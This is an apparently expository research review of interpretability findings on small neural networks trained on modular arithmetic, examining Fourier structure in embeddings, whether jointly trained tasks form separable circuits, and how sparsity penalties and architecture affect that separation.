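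A few dominant principal components can arise without an orderly learning process. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) proved in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* that a long random walk in many dimensions has about 60% of its variance in the first component and about 80% in the first two. If the walk drifts steadily in one direction, the first component captures the drift.

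Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein measured variance around the random walk's average position, whereas Xu measured it from the starting point. Measured Xu's way, the first component of a random walk accounts for 81% of the variance and the first three for 93%. In Xu's networks, the first component accounted for 90 to 97% and the first three for more than 96%. Their variance is more concentrated than a random walk's, but by much less than it appears from Xu's percentages alone.

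The same reasoning applies to the finding that no trajectory component belongs to one task. Every late checkpoint has lost its initial weights, so this loss is probably a large part of the first component. Removing that component would put much of the initial noise back into every layer, and all three tasks would fail even if their circuits were separate. This explanation fits the second and third components less well, so the effects of removing them may be evidence that the tasks depend on shared changes in the trunk.

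### The embedding table

In all 15 conditions of Xu's ablations, some changes to the weights clearly harmed one task and hardly affected the other two. This supports a modest claim of functional separation, but it is uncertain how much of the selectivity comes from the shared trunk, because the output layers alone could produce it.

No one has tested whether the tasks use different embedding dimensions. Xu kept the embedding table at its final values in the reconstruction tests and averaged the overlaps over the trunk layers. The gradient ablation may have changed the table, but the table makes up only 4% of the small network's weights, and the preprint does not report its effect separately. A high selectivity index is therefore compatible with separate dimension blocks, tilted subspaces or overlapping ones.

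In the older mask experiments, Csordás and colleagues also trained networks to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, with an extra input to indicate the operation. The masks for the two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers. The networks received each digit as a separate on-off input, so the input layer's weights work like an embedding table for digits. The greater sharing in that layer is consistent with Dalal and colleagues' finding that addition and multiplication are entangled in the embedding.

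The hidden layers showed some specialisation. In a feed-forward network, keeping only the weights for one operation usually made the network perform that operation even when the input specified the other. In a recurrent network, doing the same tended to produce invalid answers, which Csordás and colleagues took as a sign that the operations were more intertwined. Sharing was low partly because multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition.

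The networks are only loosely comparable to transformers at p = 97 because they had a different architecture and read numbers digit by digit. Their modulus, 100, is also not prime, so no single logarithm orders all the numbers for multiplication. Masks also act on individual weights, so their results depend on the choice of axes. In the rotated four-column table, addition and multiplication both need all four columns, so two masks would show complete sharing even though the tasks' subspaces are perpendicular.

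An ablation of the embedding table could distinguish these cases. The experimenter would fit the additive and multiplicative waves jointly, remove addition's directions from every row of the table without changing the output layers, and then measure performance on each task. The control would again have to remove the same amount of energy. If addition's ten directions held half of the table's energy, ten random directions would remove only about 8% on average, and it would take about 64 to remove half.

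Repeating the test by removing whole columns would show whether the separation follows the embedding dimensions. If removing addition's directions left multiplication intact but removing the columns with the most addition energy damaged it, the tasks would occupy subspaces that are tilted relative to the embedding dimensions. If each task used its own block of dimensions, multiplication would survive both removals.

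## Reuse and interference between tasks trained together

Two tasks can have separate circuits and still both contribute to a third. The quadratic task in Xu's shared-trunk networks allows this, because

x² + y² = (x + y)² − 2xy.

For 60 and 50 modulo 97, the sum is 13 and the product is 90. Squaring the sum gives 72, doubling the product gives 83, and 72 − 83 is 86. Adding the squares directly gives the same answer, since 60² is 11, 50² is 75, and 11 + 75 = 86.

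A network trained only on x² + y² gains little from using the identity x² + y² = (x + y)² − 2xy. It can add two angles proportional to the squares, while the identity requires a sum, a product, a square and a subtraction. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, Xu reports that networks trained on one task at a time learned x² + y² after 2,000 to 2,500 steps, slightly sooner than addition (2,500 to 3,100) or multiplication (2,600 to 3,000). One likely reason is that replacing x with −x never changes the answer, so about 99% of test pairs have an equivalent pair in the training half. In joint training, however, the trunk has to carry information about the sum and the product anyway, so reusing it could be easier.

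### Does the quadratic task borrow from addition?

The main evidence for reuse comes from *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, a single-author preprint by Xu from April 2026. Xu took the changes to the 131,072 attention weights over 20 consecutive training steps and found the perpendicular directions along which the weights moved most. Xu then shifted the weights along one of these directions by 0.5% of their overall size and recorded how much the trunk's final vector changed for every input pair.

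For each pair, f(a, b) is the squared length of that change. Averaging f over all pairs with the same sum gives 97 values, and their Fourier transform shows whether the nudge's effect varies periodically with the sum. The concentration is the share of the power at the strongest frequency, which would be about 0.02 if all frequencies were equally strong. For subtraction, Xu averaged over pairs with the same difference, and for multiplication, over pairs whose logarithms have the same sum.

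| Training | Strongest frequencies | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Addition alone | 26, 26 and 25 | 0.16–0.40 |
| Multiplication alone | 29 | up to 0.32 |
| Subtraction alone | 16, 6 and 32 | about 0.16 |
| x² + y² alone | 17 | 0.09 at frequency 26 |
| x² + y² with addition and multiplication | 26 | 0.20 at frequency 26 |

Xu concludes that the quadratic task inherits frequency 26 from addition when the two share a trunk. But the measure, as defined in the preprint, isn't specific to the quadratic task. Training adjusts the trunk's weights to reduce the errors on all three tasks, and Xu recorded the change in a vector that feeds all three output layers. A pattern in a + b could therefore appear because the same network is learning addition.

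The timing also counts against a simple form of reuse. According to the tables in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, the joint network reached 90% test accuracy on multiplication at step 17,900, on x² + y² at step 24,800 and on addition at step 30,500. The network therefore can't have waited for a finished addition circuit before learning the quadratic task, although the trunk might have contained a usable sum before the addition output layer could read it.

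It is also uncertain whether addition uses frequency 26 in the joint network. Xu found that frequency in a network trained on addition alone, and key frequencies usually differ from run to run. Squaring the length of the change can also double the frequency. Because cos²θ = (1 + cos 2θ)/2, a change that varies at frequency 13 appears in f at frequency 26.

The effect is modest, since a concentration of 0.20 is close to the 0.18 average for even the weaker update directions in the addition network. Xu gives a single value for each kind of training, with no spread across seeds.

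Xu addresses the identity more directly in the same preprint, using a regression to try to predict the changes in the trunk's final vector from additive waves, multiplicative waves and products of the two, which Xu calls cross-terms. The figures below are for networks trained on one task each.

| Task | Variance explained by both sets of waves | With cross-terms added |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.18–0.31 | 0.29–0.40 |
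| Multiplication | 0.12–0.27 | 0.23–0.37 |
| x² + y² | 0.03–0.04 | 0.15–0.16 |

In Xu's table, the cross-terms raise the explained variance by about 0.1 for every task, including the simpler operations that Xu claims they don't help. Addition and multiplication don't need cross-terms, so a gain of this size may come from having many more features in the regression. Xu emphasises that the cross-terms quadruple the explained variance for x² + y², but 84% of the variance for that task remains unexplained.

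Dalal and colleagues found that subtraction has the same spectrum as addition, but Xu reports a negative result for subtraction, whose leading update directions were no more concentrated than the weaker ones. Because this measure of concentration shows no clear pattern in such a simple case, it is an unreliable guide to more complicated ones.

It would be more informative to intervene on the joint network by removing only the additive waves from the trunk's internal vectors and checking whether accuracy on x² + y² falls. Xu proposes a different control, which is to train the quadratic task with either addition or multiplication as its only partner. If frequency 26 appeared with addition but not with multiplication, that would at least show which task it came from.

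### The order of learning

Joint training did not speed up learning of the tasks. When trained with multiplication at a weight decay of 1.0, addition took about 13,300 steps to learn on average, over four times as long as alone. Adding the quadratic task raised this to about 21,100 steps. The single-task runs come from a companion study whose other settings may have differed, but the gap is large.

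Xu describes a consistent order in the three-task networks, with multiplication first, then x² + y², then addition. The averages below cover three seeds at each weight decay.

| Weight decay | Multiplication | x² + y² | Addition | Seeds in exactly this order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15,300 | 18,400 | 21,100 | 3 of 3 |
| 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,800 | 26,300 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.3 | 53,900 | 54,600 | 54,500 | 0 of 3 |
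| 0.2 | 78,500 | 81,800 | 82,200 | 2 of 3 |
| 0.1 | 177,900 | 181,400 | 179,900 | 0 of 3 |

Multiplication was learned first, or tied for first, in 14 of the 15 runs. In the other run, which used a weight decay of 0.1, the quadratic task was learned first. The rest of the order was much less stable. Only six runs followed the full order exactly, and in five the quadratic task came last. The step counts also varied a good deal. In another experiment with the same seed and weight decay, addition took 25,600 steps instead of 30,500.

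With only addition and multiplication, the two tasks finished almost together. At the four higher settings, multiplication led by 67 to 200 steps on average, which is close to the interval between Xu's measurements. At 0.1, Xu reports a single exception in which addition led by 100 steps. However, addition leads by 866 steps in the preprint's averages, and one run with a 100-step lead cannot produce that figure.

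Xu attributes the order in which networks learn the three tasks to the multiplicative structure that x² + y² shares with x · y. However, x² + y² has at least as much in common with addition, because computing it directly means adding two squares. The difficulty of each task on its own doesn't fully explain the order either. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, transformers learned multiplication in 69% of the time they needed for addition, but Xu's single-task networks took about equally long on both and were fastest on x² + y².

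### Do the tasks pull the weights in different directions?

Xu also measured the cosine between the tasks' gradients. A small gradient step that reduces one task's error also reduces the other's if the cosine is positive, and increases it if the cosine is negative.

| Weight decay | Two batches of the same task | Addition against multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.77–0.84 | 0.24–0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.47–0.76 | −0.17 to 0.18 |
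| 0.1 | 0.14–0.49 | low |

At a weight decay of 1.0, the two tasks helped each other more than they interfered. Elsewhere in the preprint, Xu reports cosines of 0.15 to 0.28 between the two tasks' gradients and takes them as evidence that the tasks occupy subspaces that do not overlap. This interpretation is hard to accept because two random directions among 303,000 weights typically have a cosine of about 0.002. Batch noise also keeps even gradients for the same task from being perfectly aligned. Dividing the second column of figures by the first roughly corrects for this noise and gives an alignment between the tasks of 0.3 to 0.5.

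At a weight decay of 0.5 the agreement disappeared, and Xu suggests that the tasks were competing for capacity. The cause may instead be the stage of learning rather than weight decay. Xu notes elsewhere that the networks at 0.5 were still in the transition to generalisation when they were analysed, while those at 0.1 had finished it. Comparing networks at the same stage would separate the two explanations.

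Xu also cites the nearly perpendicular output layers as evidence for separation, but the cosines between them were close to zero throughout training, so they can't show that learning pushed the layers apart.

### Which mixtures generalise together

Interference looked different in 2024 experiments that used a token to mark the operation. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, one-layer networks learned addition, subtraction or multiplication individually from 30% of the pairs. Networks trained on all three together failed at 30%, but generalised on every operation when given a larger share of the data. Their embedding then had both the sharp peaks typical of addition and the cosine-heavy background across all frequencies typical of multiplication, as expected if the embedding holds both tasks' waves.

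In this mixture, multiplication was the slowest task, the reverse of Xu's order. This may be because addition and subtraction use the same waves, so two of the three tasks reinforced the additive components and only one reinforced the multiplicative ones. If so, replacing subtraction with division should make addition the slowest. But the networks also differed in depth, amount of training data and how they separated the operations, any of which could be responsible.

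Some mixtures helped a task that was hard to learn alone. Networks generalised on a² + ab + b² when they also trained on a² + b² and (a + b)², although the task by itself failed at the same share of the data. The 2024 study attributes this to a common representation. The algebra is even closer than that, because

a² + ab + b² = ½ [(a² + b²) + (a + b)²],

so the hard task is the average of the two easy ones. (Modulo 97, halving means multiplying by 49.) The study did not test whether the network computes the answer this way. Mixing (a + b)³ with a³ + ab, or with a³ + ab² + b, also raised test accuracy, but it levelled off before reaching 100%.

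*Small Models, Smarter Learning* (Both, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training on a second task lets a smaller network learn the first. The transformers solved nested expressions and wrote out the intermediate steps. At modulus 20, networks could learn addition with about 2.5 times fewer parameters if they were also trained on multiplication. This benefit disappeared at prime moduli.

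Both and colleagues attribute the difference to the divisors of the modulus. Because 2 divides 20, the parity of a sum or product modulo 20 depends only on the parity of the inputs, so a wave of period 2 in the embedding is useful for both operations. A prime modulus has no divisors other than 1 and itself, so at p = 97 we would not expect addition and multiplication to help each other in this way.

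Pairing addition with a task that alternates addition and subtraction didn't reduce the required size either. Both and colleagues attribute this to incompatible representations, but the result does not rule out shared waves, because sharing would remove the need for a second set of waves without making the first set smaller.

### Reusing frozen parts

The 2024 experiments also tested the transfer of frozen parts on expressions more complicated than the three basic operations. The table gives the smallest share of the pairs from which a network generalised.

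| New task | From scratch | Frozen embedding from addition | Frozen layers from multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + b | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| ab + b | 50% | failed | 30% |
| (a + b)³ | 30% | 30% | failed |
| a² − b² | 30% | 60% | 50% |
| a³ + ab | 90% | failed | failed |

Reusing frozen parts mostly worked where the algebra suggests it should. Computing 2a + b needs the waves used for addition, and the later layers can double an angle. Since ab + b equals (a + 1)b, layers that multiply can compute it once a new embedding supplies the right logarithms. For most tasks with higher powers, frozen parts did not help or made learning harder.

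A control in the same study shows that failed transfer is only weak evidence against compatible machinery. A network given frozen layers from a subtraction network could not learn subtraction itself when it had to learn a new embedding and output layer. The algorithm was suitable, so the difficulty must have been in fitting new parts to fixed ones. Successful transfer is still evidence of compatible machinery.

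### Learning addition first

A network can also learn the tasks in sequence. In *Biregular Sparse Initialization Shifts the Rate and Shape of Compositional Escape*, Castellon and Biswas trained two-layer transformers on addition until the models generalised, then introduced multiplication. Validation accuracy typically remained stuck near 43%. Their ICML 2026 abstract does not specify whether this figure covers multiplication alone or both operations, or whether training on addition continued.

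They then tried starting from networks with only 2.3% of the usual connections. In one version, the connections followed a regular pattern, with the same number in every row of a weight matrix and the same number in every column. In the control, the same proportion of connections was placed at random. They counted a run as an escape if it reached at least 95%.

| Starting connections | Escaped | Did not escape |
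|---|---|---|
| Regular pattern | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Random pattern | 4 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

A difference this large would arise by chance about 2.7% of the time. The study tested several levels of sparsity, so the evidence for the regular pattern is moderate. Most runs with the random pattern finished above 43%. Two thirds of the 15 runs finished between 50% and 95%, and only one finished below 50%.

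Castellon and Biswas suspect that the regular pattern helps because it leaves no row or column empty. This is plausible because a random pattern cuts some units off from the start. In a 128 × 128 matrix at this density, a row has about three connections on average, but a random pattern leaves about 5% of the rows with none.

Freezing the embedding table during the second phase lowered the escape rate for every type of network, including those with all their connections. This agrees with the earlier finding that a frozen addition table hinders multiplication. The lower escape rate doesn't explain why the regular pattern did better, which Castellon and Biswas leave open. Teaching multiplication first would show whether the stall is specific to addition's table or follows from learning any one task before another.

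### Shared directions and separable tasks

Xu's preprints seem inconsistent about whether the tasks share mechanisms. In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, removing a task's gradient directions harmed mainly that task. But in *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, all the tasks depended on the leading update directions to a similar degree. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* describes the tasks as overlapping in one section and as geometrically separate in another.

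The second result rests on a sharedness score. For each direction, U is the average squared size of a task's gradient along it. With three tasks, the score is

S = (U₁ + U₂ + U₃)² / [3(U₁² + U₂² + U₃²)].

The score is 1 if all tasks have the same U and 1/3 if only one task responds to the direction. It is 0.89 if one task's U is twice that of each of the others, and about 0.51 if that task's U is eight times as large. The leading directions scored 0.8 to 0.9 and the weaker ones 0.3 to 0.5, so the largest movements of the attention weights affected the tasks fairly evenly, while smaller ones mainly affected single tasks.

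A network with only two weights can produce both results. Suppose addition depends only on the first weight and multiplication only on the second, and both weights must grow from 0 to 3. If they grow together, the leading update direction is (1, 1)/√2. It affects both tasks equally, so the two-task version of the score is 1. Removing this direction from the final weights (3, 3) leaves (0, 0), so both tasks fail. Addition's own gradient direction is (1, 0), and removing that leaves (0, 3), so only addition fails.

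The tasks in this example are completely separate, but they share their leading update direction because they were learned at the same time. The update directions describe how the weights moved under the combined error of all tasks, so high sharedness doesn't imply shared circuits. Gradient ablation instead starts from one task's error and finds the weight changes to which that task is most sensitive, but selective ablation doesn't prove that the circuits are separate.

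A direct comparison would have to use the same network at the same point in training, with the same trunk weights and the output layers left unchanged. The experimenter could then split each leading update direction into a part along addition's gradient directions, a part along multiplication's, and a remainder, and remove them one at a time, with random changes of the same size as a control. If removing the addition part harmed only addition and removing the multiplication part harmed only multiplication, the direction would merely combine two separate changes, as in the two-weight example. If removing either part harmed both tasks, the tasks would depend on the same changes to the trunk.

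Because Xu calculated the update directions from the attention weights alone, even this comparison would leave the embedding table untested.

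## How far the findings extend to other tasks and models

Three claims about small arithmetic networks could extend to other tasks and models to different degrees: that training concentrates the embedding in a few Fourier components, that tasks trained together have circuits an experimenter can separate, and that a sparsity penalty produces this separation. Most work outside the original setting bears on only one claim, and evidence for one provides little support for the others.

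### Composite moduli

One discrete logarithm puts all the nonzero numbers in order when the modulus is prime, but multiplication can lose information when the modulus is composite. For example, 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 are both 12 modulo 15. In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on multiplication modulo 143, 154 and 165, as well as the prime 113. They used the same design as Nanda and colleagues and concentrated on 165, which is 3 × 5 × 11.

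The researchers sorted the numbers from 0 to 164 into eight classes by the largest factor each number shares with 165. Each class is a group under multiplication, with one member acting as 1. For example, modulo 15, the numbers that share only the factor 3 with the modulus are 3, 6, 9 and 12. Multiplying any of them by 6 leaves it unchanged, and the powers of 3 run through 3, 9, 12 and 6, so each of the four has a discrete logarithm to base 3. Larger classes can need two or three logarithms per number.

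Chen and colleagues arranged the embedding rows of each class in logarithmic order and computed the Fourier transform. In the table's totals, a cosine and its sine count as two waves.

| Largest factor shared with 165 | Numbers in the class | Key waves | Their share of the energy | Share if all waves were equally strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 8 of 79 | 97.0% | 10% |
| 3 | 40 | 7 of 39 | 96.8% | 18% |
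| 5 | 20 | 5 of 19 | 95.0% | 26% |
| 11 | 8 | 4 of 7 | 99.1% | 57% |
| 15 | 10 | 4 of 9 | 94.3% | 44% |

Sparse Fourier components appear inside each class, although the result means less for the small classes. Chen and colleagues also applied principal component analysis to the rows of each class. In every class, fewer than 20% of the components covered 95% of the variance, while random sets of the same size needed substantially more. The comparison is necessary because low dimension alone proves little, since eight vectors can vary in at most seven directions.

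Chen and colleagues examined one neuron closely and found that the classes for 3 and 5 used the same frequencies along the structure the two classes share. They suggest that the network builds larger classes from the frequencies of smaller ones.

A simpler description may be that a network could keep one set of multiplicative waves for each of the primes 3, 5 and 11, along with a signal for a remainder of zero. The remainders after division by these primes determine a number modulo 165, and the remainder of a product modulo each prime depends only on the remainders of its factors modulo that prime. The counts of key waves in the table match this description exactly. Numbers in the class for 15 differ only in their remainder modulo 11, and they have four key waves. Numbers in the class for 5 also differ in their remainder modulo 3, which adds one wave, for a total of five. The class for 3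 has the four waves for 11 and three for 5, for a total of seven. The class for 11 has 3 + 1 = 4, and the numbers that share no factor with 165 have 4 + 3 + 1 = 8.

This description also explains the random-set comparison. Numbers in one class have a remainder of zero for the same primes, so they differ in fewer ways than numbers in a random set do. The comparison shows that the classes matter to the embedding, but not that each class has a separate subspace. Chen and colleagues infer that the subspaces of the small classes overlap with those of the large ones.

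An ablation could test the prime-by-prime description. If an experimenter deleted the waves for 11 and asked the network to multiply 7 by 8, it should still favour the eleven answers with the same remainders as 56 modulo 3 and 5 (11, 26, 41, 56 and so on), but it should no longer be able to choose among them. Chen and colleagues performed no interventions and call their evidence correlational. Their main results also come from one seed, and the proposed waves explain only 71% of the variance in the scores for the largest class. The work supports the claim about Fourier components, but it does not test the two claims about separating tasks, because each network learned only one operation.

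Small prime factors should make addition and multiplication harder to tell apart. The multiplicative wave modulo 3 has the values 0, 1 and −1 at 0, 1 and 2, so it is a sine of period 3. A multiplicative wave for the prime 5 can spread over only two additive frequencies, and one for 11 over five, compared with 48 at p = 97. Addition and multiplication could then share some waves, as Both and colleagues suggested for modulus 20. For the same reason, a block-wise penalty would differ little between the two orders, and for the sine of period 3 it would be the same in both.

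The classes are all groups only if no prime divides the modulus more than once, which is true of about 61% of whole numbers. Modulo 12, for example, the square of 6 is 0, and no logarithm can represent a nonzero number whose square is 0. Chen and colleagues leave moduli with repeated prime factors to future work.

### Other operations

An embedding table can prepare an operation for the addition circuit if the operation has the form

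f(a, b) = h(u(a) + v(b)),

where u and v relabel the inputs, the sum wraps round a single cycle, and h relabels the result. Subtraction has this form with v(b) = −b. Multiplication of nonzero numbers has it with logarithms, and x² + y² has it with squares.

Modulo a prime, dividing one nonzero number by another amounts to subtracting their discrete logarithms. A network trained on division may therefore use Fourier components that show up clearly only when the numbers are ordered by logarithm. A weak periodic pattern is poor evidence against such components unless the analysis used that order.

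The expression a² + ab + b² has no obvious relabelling of this kind because its middle term depends on both inputs. Even modular arithmetic may not offer a ready-made basis for such operations.

### Networks without attention

*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* found sparse spectra with and without attention, but the transformer's spectrum was sparser than those of the two multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have only feed-forward layers. The five strongest frequencies held 98.5% of the energy in the transformer's table and about 75% in the MLPs' tables. If all frequencies were equally strong, five would hold about 10%.

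The study suggests that attention causes the transformer's greater concentration, but the comparison can't establish this, because the models were trained differently and each figure comes from one seed. The transformer used a version of Adam with strong weight decay, while the MLPs used gradient descent with far weaker decay. One of the transformer's five frequencies is frequency 0, which is just the average of each column.

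Whether an architecture learns the task can depend on the training settings. Four-layer MLPs with the same nonlinearity failed with all five seeds at one combination of width, learning rate and weight decay, and succeeded with all five at another. A single failed run with a new architecture would therefore be weak evidence about whether the findings extend to it.

An MLP can also learn modular addition without an embedding table. In *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer*, an MLP that received the two numbers as plain magnitudes generalised on addition but not on multiplication, while an MLP with an embedding table generalised on both. This is probably because a + b passes the modulus at most once, so the answer follows a straight line with one break, while at p = 97 the product ab can pass a multiple of the modulus 95 times. The claim about Fourier components in embeddings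 therefore applies only to networks with embedding tables.

#### Bilinear layers

*Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* argues that networks keep functions apart more easily if their layers multiply. A bilinear layer computes two weighted sums of its input and multiplies them,

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx),

where ⊙ means entry by entry. This should suit modular arithmetic, because adding angles requires products of sines and cosines.

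For addition modulo 97, the study tabulated each answer's score for all 97 × 97 input pairs, took the table's two-dimensional Fourier transform and calculated the entropy of the distribution of power across waves. Raising e to the entropy gives an effective number of waves. A perfect table, with 1 for each correct pair and 0 elsewhere, has 97 equally strong waves and an entropy of 4.57. Bilinear networks had an entropy of about 3.5, or 33 effective waves. Networks with the ReLU nonlinearity, which sets negative values to zero, had an entropy below 2.0, or about seven effective waves at most. The study concludes that the bilinear networks came close to the true operation and that the ReLU networks memorised a few isolated frequencies.

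The known addition circuit suggests a different interpretation. In the formula that Nanda and colleagues found, each key frequency contributes two components to this transform. Five equally weighted frequencies therefore give an entropy of ln 10 ≈ 2.3, and three give ln 6 ≈ 1.8. A network that has learned the sparse Fourier algorithm should have low entropy, while a memorised list of answers would normally be irregular and have high entropy. A large constant offset in the scores could also lower the entropy. Distance from the perfect table is a poor measure here because a network can choose the right answer without reproducing that table.

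A similar difficulty affects the results for multiplication. About 25 dimensions held 90% of the energy in the bilinear networks' score tables, and the study takes this rapid decay as a sign that the networks found the structure of the operation. But the perfect table for a nonzero answer needs about 86 dimensions to hold 90% of its energy, because it has a single 1 in every nonzero row and column, which makes its singular values nearly equal. The 25 dimensions would fit roughly a dozen multiplicative frequencies with two dimensions each, but only a Fourier transform with the inputs ordered by discrete logarithm could confirm that.

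The study's tests of separation use synthetic functions instead of modular arithmetic. In one, the network learned the sum of two products that share an input,

y = x₁ᵀAx₂ + x₂ᵀBx₃.

The experimenters then removed neurons in order of their contribution to the first product. In the bilinear network, they could eliminate nearly all of the first product while keeping more than 90% of the second. In the ReLU network, both declined together.

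This is evidence that architecture can make circuits separable without a sparsity penalty. It probably overstates the benefit for arithmetic, since a bilinear layer can compute this target exactly, while a ReLU layer has to approximate it. The two products also differ in one of their inputs, which gives the neurons an easy way to specialise, whereas addition and multiplication use the same two numbers.

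### A sparsity penalty without a Fourier basis

Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) report the closest test of the third claim outside modular arithmetic in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*. They trained an MLP with three hidden layers of 300 units on a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b), for seven-bit binary numbers a and b. Each task had its own seven output bits. They applied an ℓ1 penalty to individual weights, without assigning parts of the network to tasks as a block-wise penalty does, and used no Fourier transform.

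To find the weights that a task depends on, researchers set one weight at a time to zero and measured how much that task's outputs changed. For each task, they then kept the weights with the largest effects, at most a quarter of each matrix, and set all others to zero. In 30 networks, the remaining weights largely preserved accuracy on that task, while accuracy on the other tasks fell. The pattern was similar for logical operations such as AND and XOR, and for arithmetic on pairs of handwritten digits.

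As in Xu's ablations, part of the drop in performance on the other tasks results from the procedure itself, because each task has its own output weights. Selecting weights for addition always deletes those that lead to multiplication's output bits, which then depend only on their biases, the constants added at the end.

The remaining accuracy is hard to interpret because Shi and colleagues count correct bits, not whole answers. If the input bits are random, always outputting 0 would get about 75% of bits right for AND and 50% for XOR. Shi and colleagues attribute the differences in remaining accuracy to overlap between the tasks' computations, but such differences could arise without any overlap.

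Their measurements inside the hidden layers are better evidence. They scored each weight by how its influence was divided among the five tasks, from 0 for an even split to 1 for a weight that matters to only one task. In the deepest hidden layer, the median score after training was 0.277 without a penalty, 0.481 with a weak ℓ1 penalty and 0.883 with one five times as strong. A weight shared equally by two tasks would score 0.375, and a score of 0.883 corresponds to a split of about 95 to 5 between two tasks. A penalty on squared weights separated the tasks less in the deeper layers than the ℓ1 penalty did.

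This is fairly strong evidence that sparsity itself promotes separation, since it comes from 30 networks per setting and several penalty strengths. The score somewhat exaggerates the separation, because it ignores a task's influence on weights just outside that task's top quarter. Shi and colleagues also report each task's accuracy relative to the full network's, which would hide any general loss of accuracy caused by the penalty.

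The tasks stayed much more mixed in the first hidden layer than in the deepest one. All five use the same input bits there, much as addition and multiplication use the same embedding table, so a general penalty on weights may not be enough to separate those two tasks in the table. Shi and colleagues offer a partial explanation from a simplified linear model, in which sparse selection works only if the useful features are sufficiently distinct. Later layers may have made the features distinct enough.

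The transformer in the same work had two attention blocks and a width of 32. Shi and colleagues analysed 23 runs and left out seven that used a different batch size. Keeping the weights selected for one task again preserved that task better than the others. But all 23 runs used the same nonzero penalty strength, so they show that the selection procedure works on a transformer, but not that sparsity caused the separation. The transformer also projected its input bits directly into the 32 dimensions instead of using a table of number embeddings.

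In another experiment, the selected subnetwork for addition produced a + b as a string of bits, and the experimenters passed this and a to the subnetwork for multiplication. At the stronger penalties, the combination matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy on a(a + b). Combining subnetworks to compute a² + ab instead worked nearly as well. This shows that the subnetworks compute usable functions, but not that the original network reuses its addition circuit for a(a + b), since any accurate adder and multiplier can work in sequence if someone converts the output of one into the input of the other.

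### Overlapping circuits for string operations

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) looked for separable circuits in a larger transformer with 58 million parameters that had learned ten operations on strings of symbols, such as copying, repeating, reversing and shifting. A word in the input specified the operation.

After training, the researchers froze the network and learned a mask for each operation. The mask kept some neuron outputs and replaced the rest with their average on that operation's examples. They trained the mask to agree with the full network, with a penalty for each output it kept. As a check, they applied the method to transformers compiled from hand-written rules, and it perfectly recovered the known circuits. The penalty doesn't change the network's weights, so the experiment tests whether the circuits can be separated, not whether sparsity makes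 them separable.

The table gives the percentage of strings that the network got entirely right with only one operation's circuit intact.

| Circuit kept | Copy | Repeat | Reverse | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 99% | 0% | 10% | 1% |
| Repeat | 90% | 86% | 12% | 1% |
| Reverse | 0% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Shift | 16% | 0% | 0% | 95% |

Reversing and shifting look separate, since each circuit performs its own operation and fails completely on the other. Copying looks nested within repeating, since the repeat circuit can copy but the copy circuit can't repeat, even though repeating a string amounts to copying it twice. Operations on pairs of strings showed a similar asymmetry. The circuit for swapping the two strings also removed the second string correctly in 88% of cases, but the removal circuit never swapped them.

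The choice of replacement values may make the circuits look more separate than they are. When Mondorf and colleagues tested the reverse circuit on copying, they set the neurons outside it to their average values for reversal. Some of those neurons may encode which operation to perform. Holding them at those values would push the network towards reversal even if both operations used the same mechanism to move symbols. Averages over all ten operations would be a fairer replacement.

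The method searches for a small set of neurons that is sufficient for an operation, but this set may not include every neuron the network uses for it. Deleting the set and keeping the rest of the network would show whether the network has another way to compute the same answer.

### Language models and the unknown basis

None of these networks learned ordinary language. Of the claims about them, the one about Fourier components has the most direct support in pretrained language models. However, the waves in those models' number embeddings don't always carry usable information, and editing them doesn't always change the answers reliably. The experiments that remove arithmetic neurons don't show that addition and multiplication use different neurons.

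A larger obstacle is that algebra supplies a basis for analyzing modular arithmetic but not language. At p = 97, the nonzero numbers can be ordered in about 10¹⁵⁰ ways, and nearly all of them would hide the multiplication circuit. A language model's vocabulary has no known order in which word meanings should appear as a few waves.

Chen and colleagues point out that joining sequences of tokens resembles multiplication with a composite modulus because neither operation is generally reversible. However, this resemblance doesn't provide a transform for token sequences. Simple waves can represent multiplication because its result doesn't depend on order, but joining "hot" and "dog" gives a different result depending on which comes first.

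The other methods need less algebra, but each depends on some advance knowledge.

| Method | What the experimenter has to know in advance |
|---|---|
| Fourier penalty on dimension blocks | The right transform for each task |
| ℓ1 penalty on weights | Where one task ends and the next begins |
| Masks on a trained network | Examples of each task on its own |
| Bilinear layers | That products suit the tasks |

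Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they specified the tasks, their outputs and the relations between them. In language, the boundaries between tasks are uncertain. Translating a recipe, for example, can involve vocabulary, grammar, unit conversion and multiplication, so an experimenter who wants to isolate multiplication must first decide which examples count as multiplication.

Most methods that avoid a Fourier basis rely on individual neurons or weights. This is reasonable in hidden layers, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. It works less well in an embedding table, where a task may use combinations of many columns.

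Researchers may sometimes be able to recover the order of the numbers from the network. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, frequency 47 gives every nonzero number modulo 113 its own angle. Someone who found the corresponding plane in the embedding could read the logarithmic order off the circle, up to a renaming of the frequencies, without knowing any number theory. The method would need a task with circular structure and a circle clean enough to find among the other directions.

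Without a known basis, negative results are also hard to interpret. A flat spectrum in a language model could mean that the model has no sparse components for a task, or that the analysis used the wrong basis, as with multiplication in the usual order.
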